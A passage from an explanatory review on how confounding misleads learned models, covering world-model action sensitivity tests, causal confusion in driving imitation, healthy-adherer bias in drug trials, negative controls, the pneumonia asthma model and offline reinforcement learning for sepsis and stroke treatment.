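5. Repeat this for many states, and compare the scores where experts nearly always do the same thing with the scores elsewhere.

In symbols, the score for a state s with recorded action a is

S(s) = (1/n) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖,

where φ is the representation and the sum runs over the n alternative actions a′. In all four environments tested, scores were lower where the goal tightly constrained the experts' behaviour. The result fits the idea that the model partly predicts what the expert would do instead of what the given action would do.

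Nam and colleagues point out that a model can score low even when its predictions are right. If an agent is stuck in a corner, several different actions will leave it where it is, and a perfect model should predict the same outcome for all of them. A wrong model can also score high. In the check-up example, swapping the action should change nothing, so the misleading model would look more sensitive to the action than the correct one. The test can reveal a model that ignores actions, but a model with a confounded link between action and outcome may well pass it.

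To find out whether the model responds correctly, researchers need to know what the alternative action would really have done. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked this in simulators in *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models*. They took a recorded state, action and outcome, and adjusted the action slightly to bring the model's prediction closer to the recorded outcome. If the prediction did move closer, a planner aiming for that outcome would prefer the adjusted action to the recorded one. They then reset the simulator to the recorded state, carried out the adjusted action and measured how far the result was from the recorded outcome.

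They searched for such actions in 10,000 recorded steps from each of four environments, using two world models. Both models often ranked an adjusted action higher, and in several cases they still did so at a substantial rate with the largest adjustment tested. The researchers then carried out 1,000 of these higher-ranked actions for each combination of model, environment and adjustment size. On average, the actions missed the recorded outcome in every environment, and those with larger adjustments ended further from it.

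Part of this result is unsurprising, because if replaying the recorded action reproduces the recorded outcome exactly, no other action can match that outcome better. Almost any model also has some prediction error, which a small change of action can often reduce. Wang and colleagues accept that this may explain small adjustments, but argue that the wrong preference can mislead a planner whatever its source. They also show mathematically that when chance affects the outcome, even an ideal model can prefer the wrong action in individual cases. A similar result from medical data would therefore be hard to interpret, and nobody could return the patient to the same state to try the other treatment.

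Some evidence suggests that the wrong preferences matter in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained models to avoid them, planning success rose in every comparison, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. They evaluated only one trained copy of each model, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance in training.

### New goals for the same model

Nam and colleagues also tested whether planners could pursue new goals with models trained on expert behaviour. Each new task combined positions and actions from training in unfamiliar ways. In Avoid-T, for example, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T and Push-T Antigoal, it has to push the block in ways the experts did not. The table shows how often planners succeeded with three models that learn from images and one that receives the true positions of the objects.

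| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Model given true positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (training task) | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Push-T Antigoal | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |

Much of the drop on Avoid-T seems to come from how two of the models represented the images, rather than from what they had learned about actions. The drop resembles a behaviour-dependent shortcut, as if those two models had learned that agents always approach the block, but the model with the true positions learned from the same expert behaviour and succeeded every time.

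On the two pushing tasks, even the model with the true positions did worse than on the original task. The training data contained few examples of the pushes these tasks require, much as the hospital in the penicillin example had no records of allergic patients who received the drug. A model can therefore fail on a new task for several reasons, and the success rate alone is not enough to identify which.

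### Driving

Outside medicine, driving is the most serious practical case. Many self-driving systems learn by imitation, from recordings of what human drivers saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many video frames, so in most frames that show braking, the light is already on. A network can therefore predict the driver's actions well from the light alone. When it drives, it may fail to brake for a pedestrian because the light is still off. If engineers cover the light, the network has to learn from the pedestrian, so it can drive better with less information.

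De Haan's group tested this idea in simple control tasks and Atari games. They compared imitators that received the usual observations with imitators that also received the expert's previous action. The extra information did not harm predictions on recordings held back from training. But imitators with it did worse when they took control, because the previous action was now their own and they tended to repeat it.

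A car's own speed can cause the same error in a network trained on recordings of human drivers. In these recordings, a car that is stationary in one frame is nearly always stationary in the next. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can learn to stay stopped because the car is already stopped, even though the human driver was waiting for a red light. It can then fail to move off when the light turns green.

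More recent work suggests that common tests can reward this shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined a widely used test that compares a system's planned path with a human driver's. A simple planner given data on the car's own motion but no camera images performed about as well as systems that used cameras. Much of the test consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually correct. A system that has cameras but mostly ignores them could therefore score just as well, and unlike a planner with no cameras or other sensors, it might be put on the road.

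Driving researchers can let a system control a simulated car and see whether it brakes. The simulator has to respond realistically to the system's actions, and such a simulator is easier to build for cars than for patients.

### From mazes to practice

These experiments establish that the mechanism is real, and the exact calculation on FuzzyBear isolates it from scarce data and poor training.

These experiments provide much less evidence about how common the error is. Researchers built the mazes so that a shortcut would work perfectly during training, and the 500 random policies for meeting bears are not a sample of how doctors or drivers behave. Suau and colleagues cite earlier reports of agents in more complex environments that relied on timers, their own posture or their previous actions, so the problem also occurs outside teaching examples, but these reports don't show how often. The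 size of the error in medicine depends on how strongly patients' and doctors' choices are tied to health, which has to be measured in people.

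## How large is the error when people choose their own health care?

Researchers can measure healthy-user bias by comparing death rates between people who take a placebo faithfully and people who don't. A placebo cannot prevent a fatal heart attack, so a difference in death rates should reflect other differences between the two groups. In the Coronary Drug Project, a trial of heart drugs in men who had already survived a heart attack, men who took their placebo faithfully died at about half the rate of those who didn't.

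The trial's investigators published this comparison in 1980, and *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2016) reproduces the figures. The table shows how many men died within five years.

| Pills | Took at least 80% | Took less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 13.1 points |
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 9.6 points |

Adjusting the placebo figures for 40 characteristics recorded at the start, such as age, smoking and blood pressure, still left 16.4% against 25.8%.

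A model trained only on the men who received clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, would learn that taking it properly cuts mortality by 9.6 percentage points. But in the randomised comparison, 20.0% of all the men assigned to clofibrate died, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap is more surprising because every man had already taken at least 80% of his placebo pills in a two-month screening test. It could well be wider in ordinary care, where nobody screens out forgetful patients.

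A trial of aspirin after a heart attack found an even larger gap. According to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, among men and women given a placebo, 5.1% of those with good adherence died, compared with 22.0% of those with poor adherence. The figures for aspirin were almost the same, at 6.1% and 21.9%.

*A meta-analysis of the association between adherence to drug therapy and mortality* (Simpson, Eurich and colleagues, 2006) pooled eight trials with placebo groups, covering 19,633 people. The odds of dying (deaths divided by survivors) were 0.56 times as high among people who took their placebo reliably as among those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.43 to 0.74. For drugs that the researchers classed as beneficial, the same comparison gave a ratio of 0.55.

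These two similar ratios come from different sets of studies, so they don't show that the drugs did nothing. The "beneficial" group also includes clofibrate, despite the result of its own trial. But the similarity does suggest that we can learn little about how well a drug works by comparing good and poor pill-takers.

A drug's real effects can still appear when people who take it faithfully are compared with people who don't. In two trials of drugs that turned out to be harmful, the faithful takers had 2.9 times the odds of dying, although the confidence interval was wide, from 1.04 to 8.11. Good adherence also doesn't always go with lower mortality. The James Lind Library commentary mentions unpublished data from the Coronary Drug Project's high-dose oestrogen group, where it did not. Twice as many men failed to take their pills in that group as in the placebo group, possibly because of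 side effects, so the men who stopped may have differed from those who stopped taking placebo.

### Can measured factors explain the gap?

A data scientist would naturally give the model more information about each person. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of women aged 50 to 79, recorded an unusual amount. In *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes*, Hartz and He (2013) used the study's two hormone therapy trials, with 27,347 women in total, to look for what connected adherence to a placebo with better health.

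Women who took 80% or less of their placebo in the first year later had heart attacks at more than twice the rate of the most adherent group. Poor adherence was also associated with more strokes, breast cancers and deaths. Pill counts implied that women in the most adherent group, the reference for these comparisons, had taken more than 100% of their pills. Some had probably lost pills, and others may have taken extra.

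Hartz and He had more than 800 measured factors to choose from, including diet, income and emotional well-being. The ones that predicted adherence explained less than 4% of its variation. Adjusting for the known risk factors for each disease slightly strengthened the association between adherence and heart attacks, strokes, breast cancer or death, because the adherent women were at slightly higher risk based on those factors.

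The researchers tested whether women who took their placebo had better outcomes because they also took their real medicines more reliably. If so, the link between placebo-taking and outcomes should have been stronger among women taking medicines such as blood-pressure drugs. The researchers checked 14 types of medicine against five outcomes, and none of the 70 tests came close to statistical significance. They concluded that placebo-taking reflects important risk factors that the study had not measured. A model trained on these records could therefore have hundreds of columns about each woman and still learn that a placebo prevents heart attacks.

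Murray and Hernán had more success with the Coronary Drug Project, where they used fewer characteristics but tracked them over time. The 1980 analysis could adjust only for the men's condition at the start. If a man developed heart failure in the second year, stopped taking his pills and then died, that adjustment would not account for his heart failure.

Their method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to people whose behaviour was unusual for someone in their condition. Suppose that 100 men develop chest pain and 900 stay well, and that 50% of the first group and 90% of the second keep taking their placebo. The men who keep taking it then include 50 with chest pain and 810 without, so they are healthier as a group than the original 1,000. Counting each of the 50 as 2 men and each of the 810 as 1.11 men restores the original mix of 100 and 900. The same calculation for the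 men who stopped also gives 100 and 900, so the two groups become comparable, as long as the records contain every condition that affected both pill-taking and survival.

The original investigators also contributed to the problem by counting a missed visit as four months without pills, when men often missed visits because they were close to death. Men who had missed their previous visit died at 1.8 times the rate of men who had attended. Murray and Hernán instead carried forward the last known level of pill-taking for a short time, then dropped men who kept missing visits.

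With this change, the gap was 11.0 percentage points before any adjustment. Adjusting for the men's condition at the start reduced it to 7.0, and adjusting for what happened to them during the trial reduced it to 2.5 (interval −2.1 to 7.0). When the researchers again counted missed visits as zero pills, a gap of 7.6 points remained after full adjustment. A hospital model could easily learn the same false link if its database recorded "no data" as "no treatment".

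Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, repeated the work with a method that accounted for when each man died. The main estimate was almost exactly zero, but its interval ran from −12.2 to 13.2 points, which included the original gap. The result is encouraging, but it can't show that the adjustment removed all the bias.

Much of the gap in the Coronary Drug Project may therefore have come from illness that led men to stop taking their pills, rather than from the careful habits of those who continued. This is closer to the discharge example, where a change in health prompts the action. Illness may explain less of the gap in the Women's Health Initiative, because Hartz and He chose to use adherence in the first year, before most later illness could affect it. They adjusted only for the women's condition at the start, so their analysis cannot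 show whether better records of that first year would have helped.

People with one healthy habit do not always have others. Hollestein, Baser and colleagues (2015), in *The healthy user and healthy adherer bias*, compared 705 people who started statins in the Rotterdam Study, a Dutch population study, with 7,046 similar people who did not. The statin users were more likely to eat a healthy diet, but they smoked about as much and were more likely to drink alcohol. A correction for healthy-user bias taken from another population could therefore be too large or even in the wrong direction.

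### When a trial contradicts the records

Menopausal hormone therapy is the best-known case of people acting on such a link. Most observational studies found that women who took hormones had less heart disease. By the 1990s, according to *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?*, about half of postmenopausal women in the United States were taking hormones, and critics scolded doctors for prescribing too few. The largest randomised trial then found higher risks of heart attack and stroke and a small increase in breast cancer. These harms largely offset benefits such as fewer fractures.

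According to the guide, the earlier findings arose because women who chose hormones were more health-conscious, better able to afford treatment or healthier to begin with than women who didn't. A planner trained on their records would have got the direction of the effect on heart disease wrong. It would have recommended hormones to prevent heart attacks, although they increased the risk.

However, the trial and the observational studies enrolled different women, so the contrast between them does not measure selection alone. An experiment at a large employer in Illinois avoids this problem by measuring both who joins a health programme and what the programme does in the same group of people. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019), in *What do Workplace Wellness Programs do?*, designed a wellness programme and randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 employees could join it and what financial incentives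 they received.

In the year before the programme began, the employees who later took part had lower medical spending and healthier habits than those who did not. The programme could not have caused this difference, so it must come from selection. A model trained on the employer's records could still attribute the difference to the programme, especially if the records began when the programme did.

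The randomised comparison found much less. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* reports that after more than two years the programme had increased health screening but had no significant effect on total medical spending, other health behaviours, productivity or self-reported health. The confidence intervals were narrow enough to rule out 84% of earlier estimates for medical spending and absence from work. Some of those estimates may have been right for other employers' programmes, but it seems unlikely that so many programmes were so much better than this one. The Illinois programme may still have had small benefits.

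A wellness programme could save an employer money without improving anyone's health. In the first-year results, Jones and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a wellness programme may attract or retain employees whose medical costs are low. If so, the employer would be right to expect lower spending per employee after introducing one. But if the programme has no effect on health, a planner that offered it to employees with high medical costs to make them healthier would fail.

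### What happens after an official recommendation

The size of the bias can change when health advice changes. In *Health Recommendations and Selection in Health Behaviors* (2020), the economist Emily Oster studied vitamin supplements and diet. She found that the link between a health behaviour and good outcomes changes after experts recommend the behaviour, because people who already look after themselves are more likely to follow the advice.

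The figures from the check-up example show how this could happen with a useless vitamin. Suppose that, before anyone recommends it, health-conscious people make up half of those who take it and half of those who don't. Both groups have a heart attack rate of 10%, and the records correctly show no benefit. If a recommendation then raises the health-conscious share to 80% among those who take the vitamin and lowers it to 20% among those who don't, the rates become 7% and 13%. New studies would appear to confirm the advice.

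The publicity campaign described earlier had the opposite effect: it brought in many less careful people, which shrank the false benefit. Whether the bias grows or shrinks depends on who responds. A recommendation that reaches mainly keen readers of health news will tend to increase it, while a mass campaign may reduce it.

COVID-19 vaccination went through several such changes in a short time. Agampodi, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Biases in COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness studies using cohort design*, explain that vaccinated people are unusual when few people have had a vaccine, often because governments prioritised the old and the sick or because richer people could get appointments more easily. Once nearly everyone has had it, the unvaccinated become the unusual group. A model trained on the first months of a campaign may therefore need a different correction from one trained a year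 later, even if the vaccine and the virus stay the same.

A planner's recommendation could have the same effect as a health authority's. If careful patients are the first to follow it, the next set of records will make the advice look better than it is, and retraining the model on those records will strengthen the mistake.

### Outcomes that the treatment cannot change

Researchers often have no trial to compare with their estimate, but they may be able to find a negative control. A good negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect but that depends on the same habits and health as the outcome of interest.

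Months with little flu can serve as a control in studies of influenza vaccination, because the vaccine should have little effect on mortality then. The guide to study design describes a study that compared vaccinated and unvaccinated elderly people before, during and after the flu season. The vaccine appeared to lower mortality by a statistically similar amount all year, including months with hardly any flu.

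Another study, of 3,415 people with pneumonia, suggests how these vaccinated people may have differed from the unvaccinated. Among its elderly patients, 95% of those who had received a flu vaccine were physically independent, compared with 84% of those who had not. The flu vaccine recipients were also more likely to have had a vaccine against pneumococcal disease (68%, compared with 9%).

The comparison shows that most of the apparent reduction in deaths was probably bias. The guide goes somewhat too far in concluding that the apparent benefit during the season came from something other than the vaccine. Two figures can be statistically similar even when there is a modest real difference between them, particularly since flu causes only some of the deaths in winter. The guide also accepts that flu vaccines reduce the number of cases and the severity of symptoms.

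For COVID-19 vaccines, the control is death from other causes. Agampodi and colleagues cite a study of almost seven million people that adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity. After a first dose, vaccinated people died of causes other than COVID-19 at 0.41 to 0.55 times the rate of the comparison group, depending on the vaccine. These figures are hazard ratios, where 1 means no difference between the groups. A COVID-19 vaccine could not plausibly halve deaths from cancer and heart disease, so the vaccinated people must have already been much healthier.

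Some of this advantage is short-lived. In British data from 2021, the age-standardised death rate from all causes was 795 per 100,000 in the first three weeks after a first dose, and 1,232 afterwards. People who are acutely ill tend to postpone vaccination, which leaves fewer people close to death among the recently vaccinated. A model that predicts deaths over the next few weeks could therefore learn a larger false benefit than one that predicts deaths over the next year.

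None of this means that the vaccines failed. Suppose, in an invented example, that vaccinated people die of COVID-19 at one tenth the rate of unvaccinated people, and of other causes at half the rate. If their better health halves both death rates, the vaccine accounts for the remaining factor of 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The vaccine then prevents 80% of COVID-19 deaths, rather than the 90% implied by the raw rates. If vaccinated people had instead died of COVID-19 at half the rate, the same calculation would show no benefit from the vaccine.

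The calculation depends on the bias being equally strong for both outcomes, which is hard to check. People who accept a vaccine may also wear masks and avoid crowds, which would protect them from infection more than from cancer. The bias can also make a vaccine look less effective than it is, if frail people are more likely to get vaccinated.

### A control that caught the wrong model

A study of statins shows how a negative control can reveal that more adjustment isn't always better. Bijlsma, Vansteelandt and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of adherence to statin therapy on cardiovascular mortality*, followed 49,688 people in the Netherlands who had started taking statins. They compared these people with one another rather than with people who hadn't needed the drug. But those who took their statins more consistently might still have been healthier in other ways.

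As a control, the researchers used deaths from respiratory diseases and from endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases, which statins should hardly affect. They fitted a small model with little besides statin use, age and calendar year, and a large one that added sex and the use of several other kinds of medicine. The table gives the hazard ratio for people who took their statins fully compared with people who didn't take them at all.

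| Cause of death | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Control diseases | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The second row suggests that it would be a mistake to prefer the large model, even though it adjusts for more and finds a stronger benefit in the first row. The small model found no clear effect on the control diseases (interval 0.79 to 1.09), while the large one implied that statins prevent about a third of those deaths. Adding information had introduced bias. Bijlsma and colleagues think the most likely reason is competing risks, meaning that people who died of something else could no longer die of the disease under study.

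Dividing each figure in the first row by the one below it gives 0.75 for the small model and 0.78 for the large one. If the bias affected both kinds of death equally, both ratios imply that taking statins as prescribed reduced cardiovascular deaths by roughly a quarter. The drug still appears to work, but less well than either model first estimated.

A control test that finds no bias is weaker evidence than one that finds it. The interval for the small model allows for a false benefit of up to 21%, and a control disease may miss a bias that affects heart disease. Bijlsma's group would have preferred to use deaths from accidents and violence as the control, because cholesterol has even less to do with them, but only about 100 people in the data died that way. Later work applies the same test to generative models that simulate patients.

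### Can careful design recover the result of a trial?

Many epidemiologists would object that the hormone studies went wrong because of how researchers compared the women, and that observational data can give the right answer if the comparison is sound. Miguel Hernán, who also worked on the placebo reanalysis, tested this with colleagues in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008). They reanalysed data from the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts that had linked hormone therapy with less heart disease.

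Earlier analyses had compared women currently taking hormones with women who had never taken them. This tends to miss any harm that occurs soon after starting, because the current users are mostly women who had no trouble in their first months on the drug. Hernán's group copied the design of a trial. They compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, and kept each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started taking them.

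Most of the apparent protection disappeared. The two groups had similar rates of heart disease over the whole period. The women who had started hormones had a higher rate in the first two years, though that estimate was imprecise. Both analyses used the same women and records, so unmeasured healthy habits can't have been the only reason for the original error. A model given data on who currently uses hormones, but not when they started, would have the same flaw as the earlier comparison.

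One success could be luck, especially when the researchers already know what the trial found. The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried the approach on 32 drug trials, and Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). They used American insurance claims to imitate each trial as closely as the data allowed, then compared the estimated effects with those from the trials. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly.

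Agreement depended heavily on how well the claims data could reproduce the trial. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. Imitation was harder when, for example, treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims record few details of the drugs given, or when patients in the trial had to stop a medicine that people in ordinary care would have continued. Some of the disagreement may therefore have arisen because the trial and the claims analysis addressed different questions, not because the claims analysis was biased. The researchers divided the trials into these two groups after the main analysis, which makes the contrast less reliable than a planned comparison.

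These results are good evidence that records can support sound estimates for many drugs, but weaker evidence that they can do so for choices like the one in the check-up example. A researcher studying a diabetes drug can compare people who start it with people who start another diabetes drug. Both groups have seen a doctor, accepted a diagnosis and agreed to take medicine. The natural comparison for people who have a check-up is with people who don't, and these groups may differ in how willing they are to seek care.

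A Norwegian trial of sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel for cancer, shows how hard that comparison can be. Murray and Hernán cite it as a case where the data were not sufficient for adjustment. The researchers adjusted for several differences between the invited people who accepted the examination and those who refused it, but they had no data on smoking. After the adjustment, those who refused still had a higher death rate.

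## What have models trained on hospital records learned?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients' risk low.

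The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.) The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma link. They knew several ways to correct it, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and so might look safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could find the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

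Caruana's group later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died. Their model added together separate risk scores for each feature and for some pairs of features. It had the highest AUC of the five methods they compared, at 0.857, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The accuracy tests did not reveal the problem, because the test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients.

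Doctors can correct this model by setting the asthma score to zero or a positive value. But the right value is hard to estimate from the records, because few asthma patients in them are likely to have gone without intensive treatment. The model may also keep part of the link through related features, such as wheezing.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the uncorrected model as correct for actuarial purposes and good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals actually provide, and under that care asthma patients do have a lower risk of dying.

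### What the timing of a test reveals

The same pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy, so a missing result is associated with lower risk but doesn't cause it.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted survival three years later, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For some tests, the time a doctor ordered the test predicted survival better than the result did.

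*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, explains that hospitals routinely collect blood and urine early in the morning so that the results are ready when doctors visit the wards a few hours later. A test at another time often means that someone was worried about the patient, so a blood test at 3 a.m. can be a bad sign even if the result is normal.

A model that forecasts survival can usefully rely on the time of the test. But a planner that treated the time as a cause would move night-time tests to the morning, and doctors would be slower to find out that a patient was deteriorating. It might also treat fewer tests as a cause of better health. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, and found that those with severe illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days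 as healthy patients, and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

Delay can even look beneficial in hospital records. *Association of Time to Definitive Hemostasis With Mortality*, a study of patients with injured abdominal organs, found that those who waited longer for doctors to stop the bleeding were more likely to survive. Surgeons treat the most unstable patients first, and some of the worst injured die before reaching hospital, so the patients who wait tend to be more stable. The researchers suggest using their results to predict outcomes, not to explain them. A planner that treated the longer wait as the cause of survival would delay treatment for bleeding patients.

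Researchers building newer models know about the problem but have not removed it. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses series of results from up to 39 laboratory measurements. The researchers warn that doctors test patients more often when the disease is severe, and often because they already suspect a complication. They fill in missing results with a second model, but acknowledge that the main model still has partial access to the pattern of testing. They also measure how much this pattern contributes to the main model's predictions, which helps readers judge whether it has detected an early sign of illness or the doctor's suspicion of it.

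### The AI Clinician

The models described so far predict risk, and doctors choose the treatment. Other models recommend treatments, and are usually trained with offline reinforcement learning on hospital records. The best known is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

Many later researchers copied the design, which Sun and Tang (2025) describe in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The design divides each patient's stay in intensive care into four-hour steps. The measurements from each step describe the patient's condition, and the action is the amount of intravenous fluid and the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A common version uses five levels of each, giving 25 possible treatments, and rewards the model when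 the patient survives.

Komorowski's group reported that the AI Clinician's recommendations would have improved survival. They could not observe this directly, so they estimated it from the records by off-policy evaluation. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends. Each patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of

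probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment / probability that doctors choose it.

The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes.

This corrects for how often doctors chose each treatment, but not for reasons missing from the record. Suppose that 100 patients look identical in the database, but their doctors can see that 50 are mildly ill and 50 severely ill. Whatever the dose, 10% of the mildly ill and 50% of the severely ill will die. The doctors give a low dose to 40 of the mildly ill and 10 of the severely ill, and a high dose to the rest. Nine of the 50 patients on the low dose (18%) die, compared with 30% of all 100 patients. A policy of always giving the low dose would therefore appear to cut deaths by 40%, although the dose makes no difference.

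Long treatments also leave few patients whose care matches the new policy throughout. An 80-hour record contains 20 four-hour steps. If doctors agree with the policy 80% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, they will agree with it at every step for only about 1% of patients. The estimate may then depend on a handful of people.

Critics also object to the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure falls in the first hour and a doctor raises the dose in the second, a four-hour summary can hide which came first. Sun and Tang cite theoretical work from 2018 showing that such summaries can bias both the learned policy and its evaluation. Even so, 10 of the 13 sepsis studies they list used only four-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. With one of the two training methods they tried, policies with one- or two-hour steps gave the best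 and most stable results. But they also judged these policies by weighted importance sampling, so their comparison cannot show which policy would save more patients.

The AI Clinician is now mainly of historical interest, but later models have been evaluated in a similar way. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) reviewed it alongside a 2024 paper on sepsis, which claimed an improvement over doctors of 10 percentage points, and a 2025 paper on coronary artery disease, which claimed an improvement of 32%. According to Rhee, none of the three checked its result with fitted Q-evaluation, a method that depends less on finding patients whose treatment matched the new policy, and none reported testing whether the patients' initial prognosis could explain the gain.

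### A gain that disappeared

Rhee's study, a preprint from August 2026, shows how such a gain can appear and then disappear. It used a registry of stroke patients from 20 large South Korean hospitals. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients who were admitted after guidelines changed in 2018 and had their disability recorded three months later.

The models chose among six drug combinations, which included anti-clotting drugs and cholesterol-lowering statins, soon after the stroke and again at discharge. They used 421 features describing each patient. The reward depended mostly on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death.

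Rhee first tried five families of algorithm on an earlier version of the data. None showed a clear gain over the doctors, and one did worse. For the main analysis, Rhee used only conservative Q-learning, one of the five, which lowers its estimates for treatments that are unusual in the data. Rhee then used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a separate model to predict the rewards that would follow if the learned policy made the decisions.

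The learned policy now appeared slightly better than the doctors. The estimated gain grew when Rhee added a penalty for patients whose condition worsened markedly in the first 72 hours. Rhee then used another model to predict each patient's disability from 743 features, excluding treatment, and subtracted this prediction from the actual outcome. The table shows how the estimated gain changed.

| Reward based on | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval | p |
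|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 | 0.048 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Disability minus predicted disability | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to 0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, each minus its prediction | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 | 0.001 |
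| Disability at one year minus predicted disability | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 | 0.843 |

Even the gain of 0.0101 was small. It equals about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, since one point is worth 0.167 in these units. The study's threshold for the smallest difference that matters to patients is a whole point.

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding, because the reward reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as what the treatment did for them. Suppose that half the patients have mild strokes and end up at 1 on the disability scale, and half have severe strokes and end up at 4. There are two drugs, A and B, and neither has any effect. Doctors give A to 80% of the mild cases and 20% of the severe ones, and B to the rest. Patients on A then average 1.6 and patients on B 3.4. A model that does not fully account for severity will recommend A for everyone and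 predict a large improvement. But if we subtract the disability expected from each patient's initial condition, both drugs score zero.

This is closely related to confounding by indication, which usually makes treatments for the very ill look bad. A planner responds by choosing the alternative, so the same bias makes the new policy look good.

In principle, the subtraction should not change the comparison. The doctors and the new policy are scored on the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based on those patients' initial condition changes both scores by the same amount. The fall in the gain suggests that the evaluation had not properly separated the effects of severity from those of treatment. One possible reason is that the model predicting disability had 743 features and the policy's model only 421, so some of the features missing from the policy's model may have acted as confounders.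 If so, reward-embedded confounding is another consequence of using a partial model rather than a separate kind of bias.

Some of the fall in the three-month comparison may come from a change in the reward, because the original included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the corrected one did not. The one-year comparison doesn't have this problem, because its final reward had no such penalty or bonus before or after the correction. The whole gain disappeared in that comparison, which covered 35,744 patients.

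Rhee also corrected the two parts of the three-month reward one at a time. Correcting only the final disability score turned the estimated gain of 0.0101 into a loss of 0.0065. Correcting the penalty for early worsening as well raised the estimate to 0.0025. The first correction therefore lowered the estimate by more than twice the overall fall, so the paper attributes 218.6% of the change to it. The second step could easily be due to chance (p = 0.279), so this percentage is less precise than it looks.

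A simpler analysis, which compared predicted outcomes with and without statins and didn't use reinforcement learning, gave similar results. The apparent benefit of statins was 0.0355, but it fell by 75% after the same correction, and by 90% among the 9,900 patients for whom either choice was reasonably likely. Another analysis made three treatment comparisons and found no significant reduction in repeat strokes caused by clots in any of them. Patients on two antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood cells clumping together, did have somewhat lower mortality.

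Before the correction, hospitals whose doctors disagreed more with the policy appeared to have more to gain from following it (correlation −0.495 between agreement and gain). After it, the correlation was close to zero. A health service that trusted the first result might have pressed those hospitals to change their prescribing for no good reason.

### How far to trust the stroke study

The preprint has a single author, who works for JLK, a medical AI company in Seoul. It states several limits. The patients came from specialist hospitals in one country whose doctors mostly followed guidelines, so there was little room for improvement. About 4,900 patients had no recorded outcome at three months, and their strokes were more severe on average. The study also hardly tested planning over time, because 98.3% of the features were nearly identical at both decision points.

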